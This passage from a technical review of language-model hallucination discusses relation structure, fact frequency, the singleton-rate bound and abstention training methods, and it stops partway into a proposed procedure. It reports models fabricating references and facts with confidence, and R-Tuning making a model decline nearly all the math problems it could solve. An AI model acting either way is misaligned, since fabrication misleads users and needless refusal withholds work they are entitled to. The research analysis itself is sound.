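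The case for a shared mechanism is good, but the experiments also show that a model's earlier knowledge matters. Every model did better on real languages than on any arbitrary pairing, and Qwen tended not to link cities to the wrong languages. Peng and colleagues found a stronger effect of this kind when they replaced most of a Llama model with one small network and trained it on cities and their countries. It inferred the right country for 98% of new cases, but only 23% when they had shuffled the pairs. A large model may therefore be most likely to adopt a false rule when the rule fits associations the model has already learned.

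### Why confidence doesn't reveal the exceptions

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, directly varied the strength of a rule. They invented 20,000 people and linked surnames to attributes such as birth city and employer. The surname determined the attribute with a set probability; otherwise, they chose the attribute at random.

Some methods of detecting false answers worked well when surnames carried no information about a person's attributes, but most methods failed when surnames determined 90% of attributes, including methods that read the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues also trained the models to say "I don't know" about people who were absent from the training data. Models of every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters said this less often as the link between surnames and attributes grew stronger. They evidently used familiar surnames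 to answer even when they knew nothing about the person.

They found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-5 and three other large models ordinary factual questions. The models were more confident and gave the same answer more consistently when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For the two smaller models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest association. This is weaker evidence about false rules, because names also appear together when the answer is true. But it agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors built on familiar associations look much like correct recall.

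### Telling inference from recall

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates a model's answers into exact recall, guesses, and heuristics such as judging by a person's name. All three can produce correct answers, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

A tester can use exceptions to check whether a model recalls people's nationalities or infers them from birth country. The tester chooses people whose birth country the model knows, some with that country's nationality and some with another. A model that recalls nationalities should do about equally well on both groups, while one that infers them will be right about nearly everyone in the first group and wrong about nearly everyone in the second.

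Suppose a model gives the right nationality for about 99% of the people who fit the rule and 40% of the exceptions. This would mean it recalls the nationality of about 40% of the exceptions and applies the rule to the rest. If one person in ten is an exception, its overall accuracy is 93%, which would hide how often it gets the exceptions wrong.

The 40% may not apply to people who fit the rule. Writers often mention an unusual nationality, as in "German-born American actor", but leave out an expected one. So the model may recall fewer of the ordinary cases and infer more. The tester should also match the two groups for fame.

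### Is it dishonest to infer?

Consider two replies about a woman whose birthplace the model knows but whose nationality it doesn't:

- "She was born in Lyon, so she is probably French."
- "She is French."

The first is accurate even if she turns out to be Belgian, because it claims only what the evidence supports, and it gives the reader a fact to check. The second would be false, and the reader would have no reason to doubt it.

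A model can state an inference without labelling it and still be honest. People often state conclusions without explaining how they reached them, and nobody expects a model to label the inference that a resident of Indianapolis lives in the United States. Someone who states a fact flatly is mainly claiming that it is true, not that they remember reading it. An unlabelled inference is misleading when readers would think it more certain than it is, or when the model adds a false claim about its source, such as "according to her biography".

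How much a label matters depends on how often the rule fails and what the reader will do with the answer. A one-in-ten chance of error may be acceptable in a pub quiz but not on a visa application.

Labeling an answer as an inference also doesn't prove how the model reached it. Khandelwal and Pavlick found correct answers with no trace of the intermediate step, so a model might support "probably French" with "she was born in Lyon" even if it reached "French" another way. The reply is still useful if the birthplace is correct and "probably" is justified, and graders can check both without looking inside the model.

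For a composed relation, the grade should depend on what the model knows as well as on what it writes:

| What the model knows | Reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Her birthplace only | "Born in Lyon, so probably French" | Labelled inference |
| Her birthplace only | "She is French" | Unlabelled inference, right or wrong |
| Her birthplace only | "I don't know her nationality" | Abstention |
| Nothing about her | "She is French" | Fabrication |
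| Nothing about her | "Born in Lyon, so probably French" | Fabricated birthplace |

The last reply is the hardest to catch because it looks like careful reasoning. A tester can find such replies by asking about invented people. Rewarding a model for saying "probably" without checking the premise could encourage this kind of answer.

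## Separating relation structure from how often a fact was seen

The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France probably appears many thousands of times in a language model's training text, but the name of Yehudi Menuhin's father may appear in only a few biographies. Facts of some relations appear far more often than facts of others. If models fabricate answers when the facts appeared rarely or never in training, fabrication rates could differ between relation types even if relation structure had no effect.

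"How often" can refer to four different counts:

| Count | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject popularity | How often text mentions the subject | Mentions of Yehudi Menuhin |
| Fact frequency | How often text states the triple | Statements that Moshe Menuhin was his father |
| Relation frequency | How often text states any triple of the relation | Statements about anyone's father |
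| Answer frequency | How often an object appears as an answer | Statements that name Moshe Menuhin as a father |

The first two counts are zero for every question about an invented subject. They can explain why a model lacks the fact, but not why it names a country for an invented landmark more readily than a chief executive for an invented company. Relation frequency and answer frequency could still explain that difference.

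### Frequency predicts errors

In 2023, Alex Mallen and others tested this on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 Wikidata relations. They measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. The models of the time were more accurate on popular subjects, but this link varied by relation. It was weaker for countries and sports, where accuracy was often high even for obscure subjects. Mallen's team suggested that models could guess these answers from the subject's name or by giving a common answer. Accuracy was lower for authors and directors, and in larger models it depended more on popularity. The effect of popularity therefore seems to depend on the set of possible answers.

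Newer models show a similar effect of frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real and relevant, and used the number of publications on a topic as a stand-in for how much the models had read about it. For 16 open models, the best-fitting formula was

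quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of publications, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 publications and 0.46 on one with 100,000. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency explained another 18%.

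Even very large models scored lower on topics with few publications. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

These scores measure errors when models almost never abstained. The models were instructed to provide only the list, and they refused in only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic. Some models filled the gaps with default answers. For example, Qwen3-8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

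*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could give the right code for a medical concept in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms. The correlation between how often a concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it was only −0.04. Fact frequency could still matter, although this result appears to contradict it, because the summaries show how common a concept is in hospitals, and a condition can be common there even though few texts print its code.

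Frequency may also affect how linear a relation is. In 2025, Jack Merullo and others found that a linear map for a relation consistently formed in OLMo-7B once the relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training text. In the older model GPT-J, it took about 2,000 times. Some relations became linear with fewer co-occurrences. If frequency partly explains linearity, it could also partly explain the correlation Lu and colleagues found between linearity and fabrication.

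### The singleton rate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, have a minimum error rate. This minimum depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Fifty celebrities appear 16 times each, and 200 other people appear once each. The singleton rate is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, although 80% of the people appear only once.

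This rate estimates how often the model will get a question that its training text didn't cover. If a randomly chosen one of the 1,000 statements had come last, it would have been about someone new only if that person appears in no other statement, which is true of 200 statements. So roughly 20% of further statements like these should be about people whose birthdays the model has never read. A model that imitates its training text will still supply dates for them, and nearly all will be wrong, even if the model remembers all 200 singletons perfectly.

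The full result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it favors and how often those answers occur in the training text.

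Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and no miscalibration, the minimum error rate is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. The minimum falls to 7.7% with one million examples, and with 10,000 the formula no longer gives a minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% with 100 million examples, so the 18% minimum is close to the best such a model can do.

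The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, that every possible answer is equally likely to be right, and that one answer reveals nothing about another. Birthdays roughly fit this description, but many relations don't:

- If a model can infer nationality from birthplace, or a wife from a statement about her husband, then one answer does reveal something about another.
- A parent can have several children, so the question has more than one right answer.
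- Landmarks are not spread evenly across countries, so a model that always names a common country will often be right.
- With only ten wrong answers, the term 2/E is 20 percentage points, which cancels a singleton rate of 20% completely.

The theorem therefore applies best to relations with the least structure. It also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

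Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a case that the singleton rate doesn't explain. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, as expected, since text repeats them constantly. But models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles also tend to appear in many places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

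Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying the singleton rate directly. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. They then trained small neural models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in T5-small's training reduced false statements by about 40%. They attribute the drop to miscalibration, because the repetition made the model overconfident about what it had already learned and less likely to produce rarer combinations. In GPT-2 models, repetition helped only when it came early in training, reducing false statements by 8% to 10%.

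### A minimum for errors, not for fabrication

In the theorem, the error rate is the share of all replies that are errors, and "I don't know" is a valid reply. The fabrication rate excludes correct answers, so two relations with the same singleton rate can have very different fabrication rates.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the model is badly miscalibrated. If the training text gives a birthday in 90% of cases and lists it as unknown in the other 10%, the model abstains far too often. Its δ is 0.9, much larger than the singleton rate, so the formula requires no errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Assistant training can teach a model to abstain far more often than its training text does, although they argue that most tests discourage abstaining by giving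 it no credit.

The theory also suggests measuring how often text describes a fact as unknown. Suppose training text does this for 10% of subjects in two relations, a landmark's country and a person's father. For the other 90%, the most common country accounts for 20% of answers and the most common father for 0.1%. A calibrated model that knows nothing about a new subject gives "unknown" a probability of 10% in both relations, but gives the most common country 18% and the most common father 0.09%. If it always gives the most likely reply, it will fabricate a country for every unfamiliar landmark and abstain when asked for any unfamiliar person's father.

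In this example, both relations are many-to-one, and admissions of ignorance are equally common in text about each. Default answers cause the difference. Real assistants are more complicated. In Lu and colleagues' regressions, for instance, the effective number of answers predicted fabrication better than the share of the most common answer did.

### Training with equal exposure

Researchers can control how often a model sees each fact by training it from scratch on triples alone. Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). Each triple appeared exactly once per pass through the data, so no fact was repeated more than another. They split the data by subject, so all the tracks on an album, for example, went into the same set, either training or test.

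After many passes through the smallest training set, the largest model still gave a wrong object for about 5% of the facts it had trained on. Always choosing its most likely answer reduced this to about 1.5%. For subjects held back from training, no model had an error rate below 50%. Models needed at least 20 passes to learn most of the facts, but long training made them worse at guessing unseen ones.

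With an error rate near 50%, the best models got about half of the unseen facts right. They can't have memorized these facts, so they must have inferred or guessed them. This was probably much easier for relations with few possible answers than for track names and dates of birth, which Hron and colleagues give as examples of facts that require memorization. However, their main results combine all relations, so they don't show whether a relation's structure affects the error rate when facts are seen equally often.

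The experiment also can't measure fabrication rates, because the models learned to complete every triple with an object and had no way to abstain. Showing each triple equally often doesn't equalize how often each answer appears. If a million people in the graph are American, "United States" appears as the answer a million times in each pass.

A modified version could test structure more directly by training a small model on Wikidata triples, with the object replaced by "unknown" for a random 10% of subjects in every relation. Researchers would then ask the model about new subjects and compare fabrication rates between relations with similar answer spaces and equal numbers of triples. Any difference in those rates couldn't come from how often the model had seen the facts, the relation or the word "unknown".

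### Subjects with no exposure at all

*PhantomBench* comes close to holding exposure at zero in ordinary models, because Jung and Gonen kept only names with no match in a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text. The table shows how often six models gave an answer when asked for a date or place connected with something that doesn't exist.

| Model | Invented a date | Invented a place |
|---|---|---|
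| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.7% | 83.5% |

Every model invented places more often than dates. On smaller samples, the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash also did so, inventing dates in about 14% of cases and places in about 27%. Subject popularity is unlikely to explain the difference, since none of the names appeared in the collection. The wording of the questions might explain it, because some place questions asked where people commonly use a term, which invites a vague answer. The rate of invention depended far more on the model than on the question.

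Models' abstention rates on invented concepts also seem to track their rates on rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on nonexistent concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with rates on concepts that appear at most 15 times in the collection, compared with 0.31 for concepts that appear at least 500 times. This supports testing with invented subjects, but it doesn't show that the same relations cause problems in both cases, because much of the correlation could come from some models abstaining more often in general.

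Invented names vary in how familiar they are. Models fabricated slightly more about names that resembled real ones (correlation 0.21), so a tester who uses different names for different relations should check that the names look equally plausible.

Larger models know more facts, but they don't reliably abstain more often. In the Qwen3 family, the rate at which models invented places for nonexistent events and works fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found a similar split in programming. The rate at which models accepted requests for theoretically impossible things fell from 84% in the smallest group to 32% in the largest, but the largest models still fabricated in response to 85% of prompts about nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Model size and exposure therefore predict what a model knows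 better than they predict whether it will fabricate when it doesn't know.

### A regression on individual questions

To compare the explanations, a tester can use a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that a model fabricates instead of abstaining:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u + v

Each x is a property of the question or its relation, and each b is the estimated effect of that property with the others held constant.

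| Property | How to measure it | Varies within a relation? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject popularity | Log of mentions in the training text, or of Wikipedia page views | Yes |
| Fact frequency | Log of the number of passages that state the triple | Yes |
| Relation frequency | Log of the number of passages that state any of a fixed sample of its triples | No |
| Answer space | Log of the effective number of answers | No |
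| Cardinality | Log of objects per subject, in the direction of the question | No |
| Direction | Share of statements that name the question's subject first | Yes |
| Pattern | Yes or no for symmetric, has a named inverse, and composed | No |

The tester needs to add 1 to each count before taking the log, since the log of zero is undefined. Invented subjects have no statements to count, so the tester can use the relation's average for direction. Measuring fact frequency requires an open model with searchable training text, such as OLMo 2. Even then, a search for passages containing both names will return some that mention the two people for another reason.

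The terms u and v are random effects. Each relation has its own u to account for differences in fabrication that the listed properties don't cover. Each subject has its own v because one invented name may seem more real than another in every question about it.

Leaving out u makes the results look far more certain than they are. Suppose a tester asks 200 questions about each of 15 relations, and 30% of the variation in replies comes from differences between relations. If the tester wants to estimate the effect of a property that varies only between relations, each question provides 1/(1 + 199 × 0.3), or about 1/61, as much information as an independent one, so the 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 49 independent ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their analysis, which treated 384 combinations of model and topic as independent.

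The tester should fit the regression separately to invented and real subjects, since only real ones can show the effects of popularity and fact frequency. For real subjects, though, the regression can include only facts that the model lacks, and this selection can distort the results. If a fact appears 10,000 times in text and the model still can't produce it, the fact is unusual in some way, perhaps because it involves an ambiguous name.

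The next step is to predict fabrication rates for relations the regression hasn't seen. The tester leaves out one relation, fits the regression to the rest, predicts the missing relation's rate, and repeats this for every relation. The tester should leave out a relation and its inverse together, because they share the same triples. Holding out random questions would make the test too easy, since the regression could learn the rate for fathers from other questions about fathers.

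Three versions are worth comparing: one with only the frequency measures, one that adds the answer space, and one that also adds cardinality, direction and pattern. If their average errors on unseen relations are 20, 12 and 11.5 percentage points, structure adds almost nothing beyond the answer space. If the last figure is 7 instead, structure improves the predictions beyond what frequency and the answer space achieve. Either result applies only to the model and prompt tested.

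### Why fifteen relations are too few

Properties of relations tend to be correlated. Relations with few possible answers are often many-to-one, and text may also state them more often. A regression can estimate the combined effect of two correlated properties, but dividing that effect between them is difficult.

Suppose two properties contribute equally to fabrication and together explain half of the variation between relations. If n is the number of relations and r is the correlation between the properties, the standard error of each effect is roughly

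√(0.5 / ((n − 3)(1 − r²)))

The table shows the true effect of each property with its 95% margin of error. An effect of 0.5 means raising the property by one standard deviation raises the fabrication rate by half a standard deviation.

| Relations | Uncorrelated properties | Properties with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.37 ± 0.74 |
| 60 | 0.50 ± 0.19 | 0.37 ± 0.31 |
| 150 | 0.50 ± 0.12 | 0.37 ± 0.19 |

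With 15 relations and a correlation of 0.8, the margin is twice the size of the effect. A study could easily find a large effect for one property and none for the other, even though both matter equally. Asking 2,000 questions about each relation instead of 200 would barely help, because there would still be only 15 relations. The regression described above includes more than two properties that vary only between relations, so it would need more relations than this table suggests.

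*KAMEL* alone covers 234 relations, which is enough for a tester to choose ones where the number of possible answers is less correlated with how often text states the facts. The country of a landmark has few answers and high frequency, because many landmarks share a country and text often states where they are. The director of a film probably has many answers and high frequency. The constellation of a faint star has few answers and low frequency, while the father of a minor official has many answers and low frequency. With 15 relations of each kind, the two properties would be nearly uncorrelated, and the margin for 60 relations would fall from 0.31 to 0.19.

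## Training models to abstain where fabrication is likely

A developer who has measured how often a model fabricates facts for each relation can use the results to choose examples for honesty training. The aim is a model that responds "I don't know" when it lacks a fact and still answers when it has one. Several methods make models abstain more often, but they also tend to make them decline questions they could have answered.

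### How ordinary fine-tuning can teach fabrication

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with answers. If the model lacks some of the facts in those examples, it may learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2, an older Google model, and questions made from Wikidata triples. They kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share that contained facts the model lacked.

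The model learned the missing facts slowly, and as it learned them it became worse at recalling facts it already had. A simple formula fitted its accuracy on new questions, in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of facts the model already knew and learned to give in training. U is the same share for facts it didn't already know. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, accuracy is 36.4% when the model learns all of them and 40.6% when it learns only the known ones. On seven relations absent from training, the effects of K and U on accuracy shrank to 3.2 and −3.0. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore make the model less accurate about who founded a company.

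Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that lacks the fact needed to answer a training question can still reduce its training error by learning which reply does best on average for such questions. They call this reply a "blind guess" and argue that the model gives it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

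To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The trained model still favored the right letter on familiar questions, but tended to choose B or C on unfamiliar ones. They then changed the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model's abstentions no longer depended on familiarity. To teach a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge, the labels therefore have to be assigned according to what it knows.

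Kang and colleagues describe a single blind guess, much like a default answer, that a model gives to all unfamiliar questions. But a question also names the relation it asks about, so a model could learn a separate guess for each relation. It might then say "I don't know" when asked who someone's father is, but still answer that unfamiliar landmarks are in the United States. Whether this happens determines how much a developer gains by choosing training examples separately for each relation.

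### Training on examples of abstention

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) built one of the first training sets of this kind. They asked a model each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. In a second version, they replaced the correct answer with a refusal wherever the model had been wrong.

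Asking a model each question only once mislabels many facts. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, making 170 replies per question. The right answer never appeared for 36% of questions. For another 17% it appeared only in the random samples, and for 23% it was the most likely answer under some prompts but not others. A tester who checked only one most-likely answer per question would label all of that 17% and some of the 23% "unsure". At least 32% of the questions with that label would then be ones the model could answer, and training on them would teach the model to deny knowledge it has.

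Refusals used as training targets should also be worded to claim only that the model doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 16 that included "There is no scientific evidence" and "It is impossible to know". After training, a model replied that it was impossible to know where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died. This reply avoids inventing a place, but it is false because he is known to have died in Paris.

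Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set of half known and half unknown questions. Without the change, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With it, the model answered 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions and wrong ones from 57.0% to 22.4%, so the model gave about five fewer wrong answers for each correct one it lost.

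A later method, ConfQA, reduced fabrication more but had a larger drawback. In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B on 3,000 questions about single attributes from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. They trained the model to answer the questions it had previously got right and to say "I am unsure about the answer" to the rest. In both training and testing, they also told it to answer only if confident.

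| Test questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, the source of the training questions | 52.0% → 31.5% | 26.0% → 5.2% | 22.0% → 63.3% |
| IMDb, about films | 44.8% → 32.5% | 21.0% → 4.2% | 34.2% → 63.3% |
| SimpleQA, about obscure details | 20.0% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 2.1% | 44.1% → 93.1% |
| CRAG, simple and multi-step questions | 58.7% → 39.4% | 25.7% → 4.4% | 15.6% → 56.2% |

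Without training, the instruction had little effect, leaving wrong answers on DBpedia at 26.2%. In SyntHal, however, inviting the model to say "I don't know" had removed nearly all fabrications about invented subjects. Real subjects are probably harder because the model recognizes many of their names.

On SimpleQA, the trained model lost three quarters of its correct answers. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, but the loss is so large that it almost certainly includes facts the model had learned.

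### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

Fine-tuning on fixed replies requires someone to decide in advance which questions the model should decline. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's own replies and making high-scoring ones more likely, so training favors abstaining when it scores higher on average than answering.

Most benchmarks reward guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is q, the average score for answering is

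q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a cost of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

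In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the first of these rules, scoring right answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on it and three other such sets. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B, from memory and with retrieved documents in the prompt. The model abstained on the remaining questions.

| Training | From memory: correct | From memory: wrong | With documents: correct | With documents: wrong |
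|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Reward of −1 for abstaining as well as for wrong answers | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

When models answered from memory, TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and correct ones by only about one percentage point. R-Tuning left more wrong answers and cut correct ones by 12 points. It also made the model abstain unnecessarily. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the model without either kind of training solved 83.0% and the TruthRL model solved 84.6%.

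Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. With scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, a model should in theory answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. On CRAG with documents, raising the score from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and correct ones from 56.6% to 50.5%, so it removed more correct answers than wrong ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

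A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow any threshold given in the prompt. They attribute the failure of an earlier attempt to a common step in reinforcement learning that rescales the scores within each group of replies. Suppose half the replies to a question are wrong and half are abstentions. At a threshold of 0.75, wrong replies score −3 and abstentions score 0, which puts them 1.5 below and above the mean. At 0.9, they score −9 and 0, or 4.5 below and above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and 1, so the training signal is the same at both thresholds even though the penalty for a wrong reply is three times as large at 0.9.

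Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division and gradually shrinks the scores at high thresholds so that very large penalties don't destabilize training. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. These are averages over eight benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and science.

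On obscure facts, the model learned to answer less often but not which questions to answer. The 30-billion-parameter version could answer only about 8% of *SimpleQA Verified*. When it answered, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points across ten thresholds, compared with 37.2 for a model trained only for correctness. Its average score improved from −0.309 to −0.132, evidently because it answered fewer questions. Confidence control can do little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as He and colleagues suggest. The training questions, which were mathematical or required several steps, may also have taught the model little about judging single facts.

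### When the most common answer is usually right

The threshold rule can reward guessing on relations with few possible answers, because a model can have a high chance of being right without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose one answer is right for 80% of a relation's subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that always gives this answer scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. Abstaining scores 0, so training will reinforce giving that answer by default.

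Breed is one such relation in *KAMEL*, where nearly every animal whose breed the questions asked for was a Thoroughbred. Inferring nationality from birth country has the same problem. By contrast, if the most common father is right for 0.1% of people, guessing him scores about −3. The rule therefore strongly discourages guessing fathers, on which models already tend to abstain, but does little to discourage guessing on the relations with the strongest defaults.

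The gap affects only the few relations that are so lopsided. If the most common country accounts for 20% of landmarks, guessing it at a threshold of 0.75 scores −2.2 on average. A developer could raise the threshold above 0.8 to cover the lopsided relations, but the model would then also withhold facts that it recalls with 80% to 90% reliability.

Another option is to mix in invented subjects, for which every specific answer is wrong. If a fraction f of the unfamiliar subjects are invented, the common answer is right for only 0.8 × (1 − f) of them. That share drops below 0.75 once f exceeds about 6%. Under TruthRL's scoring, where the threshold is 0.5, f has to exceed 37.5%. This assumes the model can't tell invented names from obscure real ones. If it can, it will learn to abstain on the invented ones and keep guessing on the rest.

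This abstention training makes the model decline questions that it would have answered correctly four times out of five. A labeled guess, such as "Most racehorses are Thoroughbreds, so probably a Thoroughbred", gives the user the likely answer without claiming to know about the particular horse. The scoring rule gives that reply the same score as a flat "Thoroughbred", so a developer who prefers the labeled guess has to score it separately.

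### Does abstention transfer to other relations?

No developer can train on every relation, so abstention has to carry over to some that training left out, and two findings give reason to expect that it will. Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names that worked for players, films, cities and songs. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found in small-scale experiments that models were overconfident about people absent from training, but less confident about them than about people they had seen. Training could connect a signal like this to "I don't know" for all relations at once.

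R-Tuning provides the most direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues divided ParaRel, a set of factual questions, into 31 domains, which probably correspond to relations such as citizenship and place of death. They trained models on 15 domains and tested them on those and the other 16. The table shows results for the version of R-Tuning that replaces answers with refusals, recalculated as shares of all questions.

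| Model | Domains | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | Correct after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Trained | 37.0% | 7.7% | 55.4% | 12% | 60.6% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Unseen | 18.0% | 22.8% | 59.2% | 28% | 38.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Trained | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% | 10% | 63.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Unseen | 19.5% | 8.6% | 71.9% | 11% | 43.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | Trained | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% | 9% | 66.5% |
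| LLaMA-13B | Unseen | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 9% | 41.8% |

Abstention transferred almost completely in the two larger models. When they didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining about as rarely on unseen domains as on trained ones. In the smallest model, that rate of wrong answers more than doubled on unseen domains. All three gave far fewer correct answers than models trained to answer every question, so needless abstention transferred as well.

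The choice of training questions affects how well abstention carries over to new questions. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B with R-Tuning on two different sets and tested each version on SimpleQA. After training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mixes facts and reasoning, the model answered 41.7% of questions wrongly, more than before training. After training on DBpedia attributes, it answered 13.0% wrongly, but its correct answers fell from 20.3% to 3.7%. Training on simple facts seems to reduce errors on other simple facts more than training on a mixed exam does.

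A threshold for abstaining may transfer less well to new data than the confidence score it is applied to. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) studied a different task, in which a model must detect when the text in its prompt lacks the answer. On new datasets, the trained score still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but the fixed threshold no longer fitted. If the same is true of recalled facts, developers may need to reset the threshold for each relation but could keep the same training.

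Training to abstain also transfers poorly between kinds of error. In experiments by Cheang and colleagues, a model trained to decline questions it had answered by guessing blindly rarely declined questions where a familiar association had misled it. A survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) lists as an open question whether abstention can generalize across tasks and domains.

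These results pool many relations, so they can't show whether abstention learned on few-answer relations carries over to symmetric or composed ones. No published study seems to have chosen abstention examples by relation structure. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may need stricter checks before answering questions about highly linear relations, but they didn't train any models. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) separates types of knowledge in training, but its purpose is to study how new facts cause hallucinations. The procedure below is therefore an untested proposal that combines methods researchers have tested separately.

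### A procedure for choosing examples by relation

1. **Find out what the model knows.** Ask each question about real subjects at least 20 times, with varied wording, and treat a fact as known if the right answer ever appears. For symmetric and inverse relations, ask in both directions.
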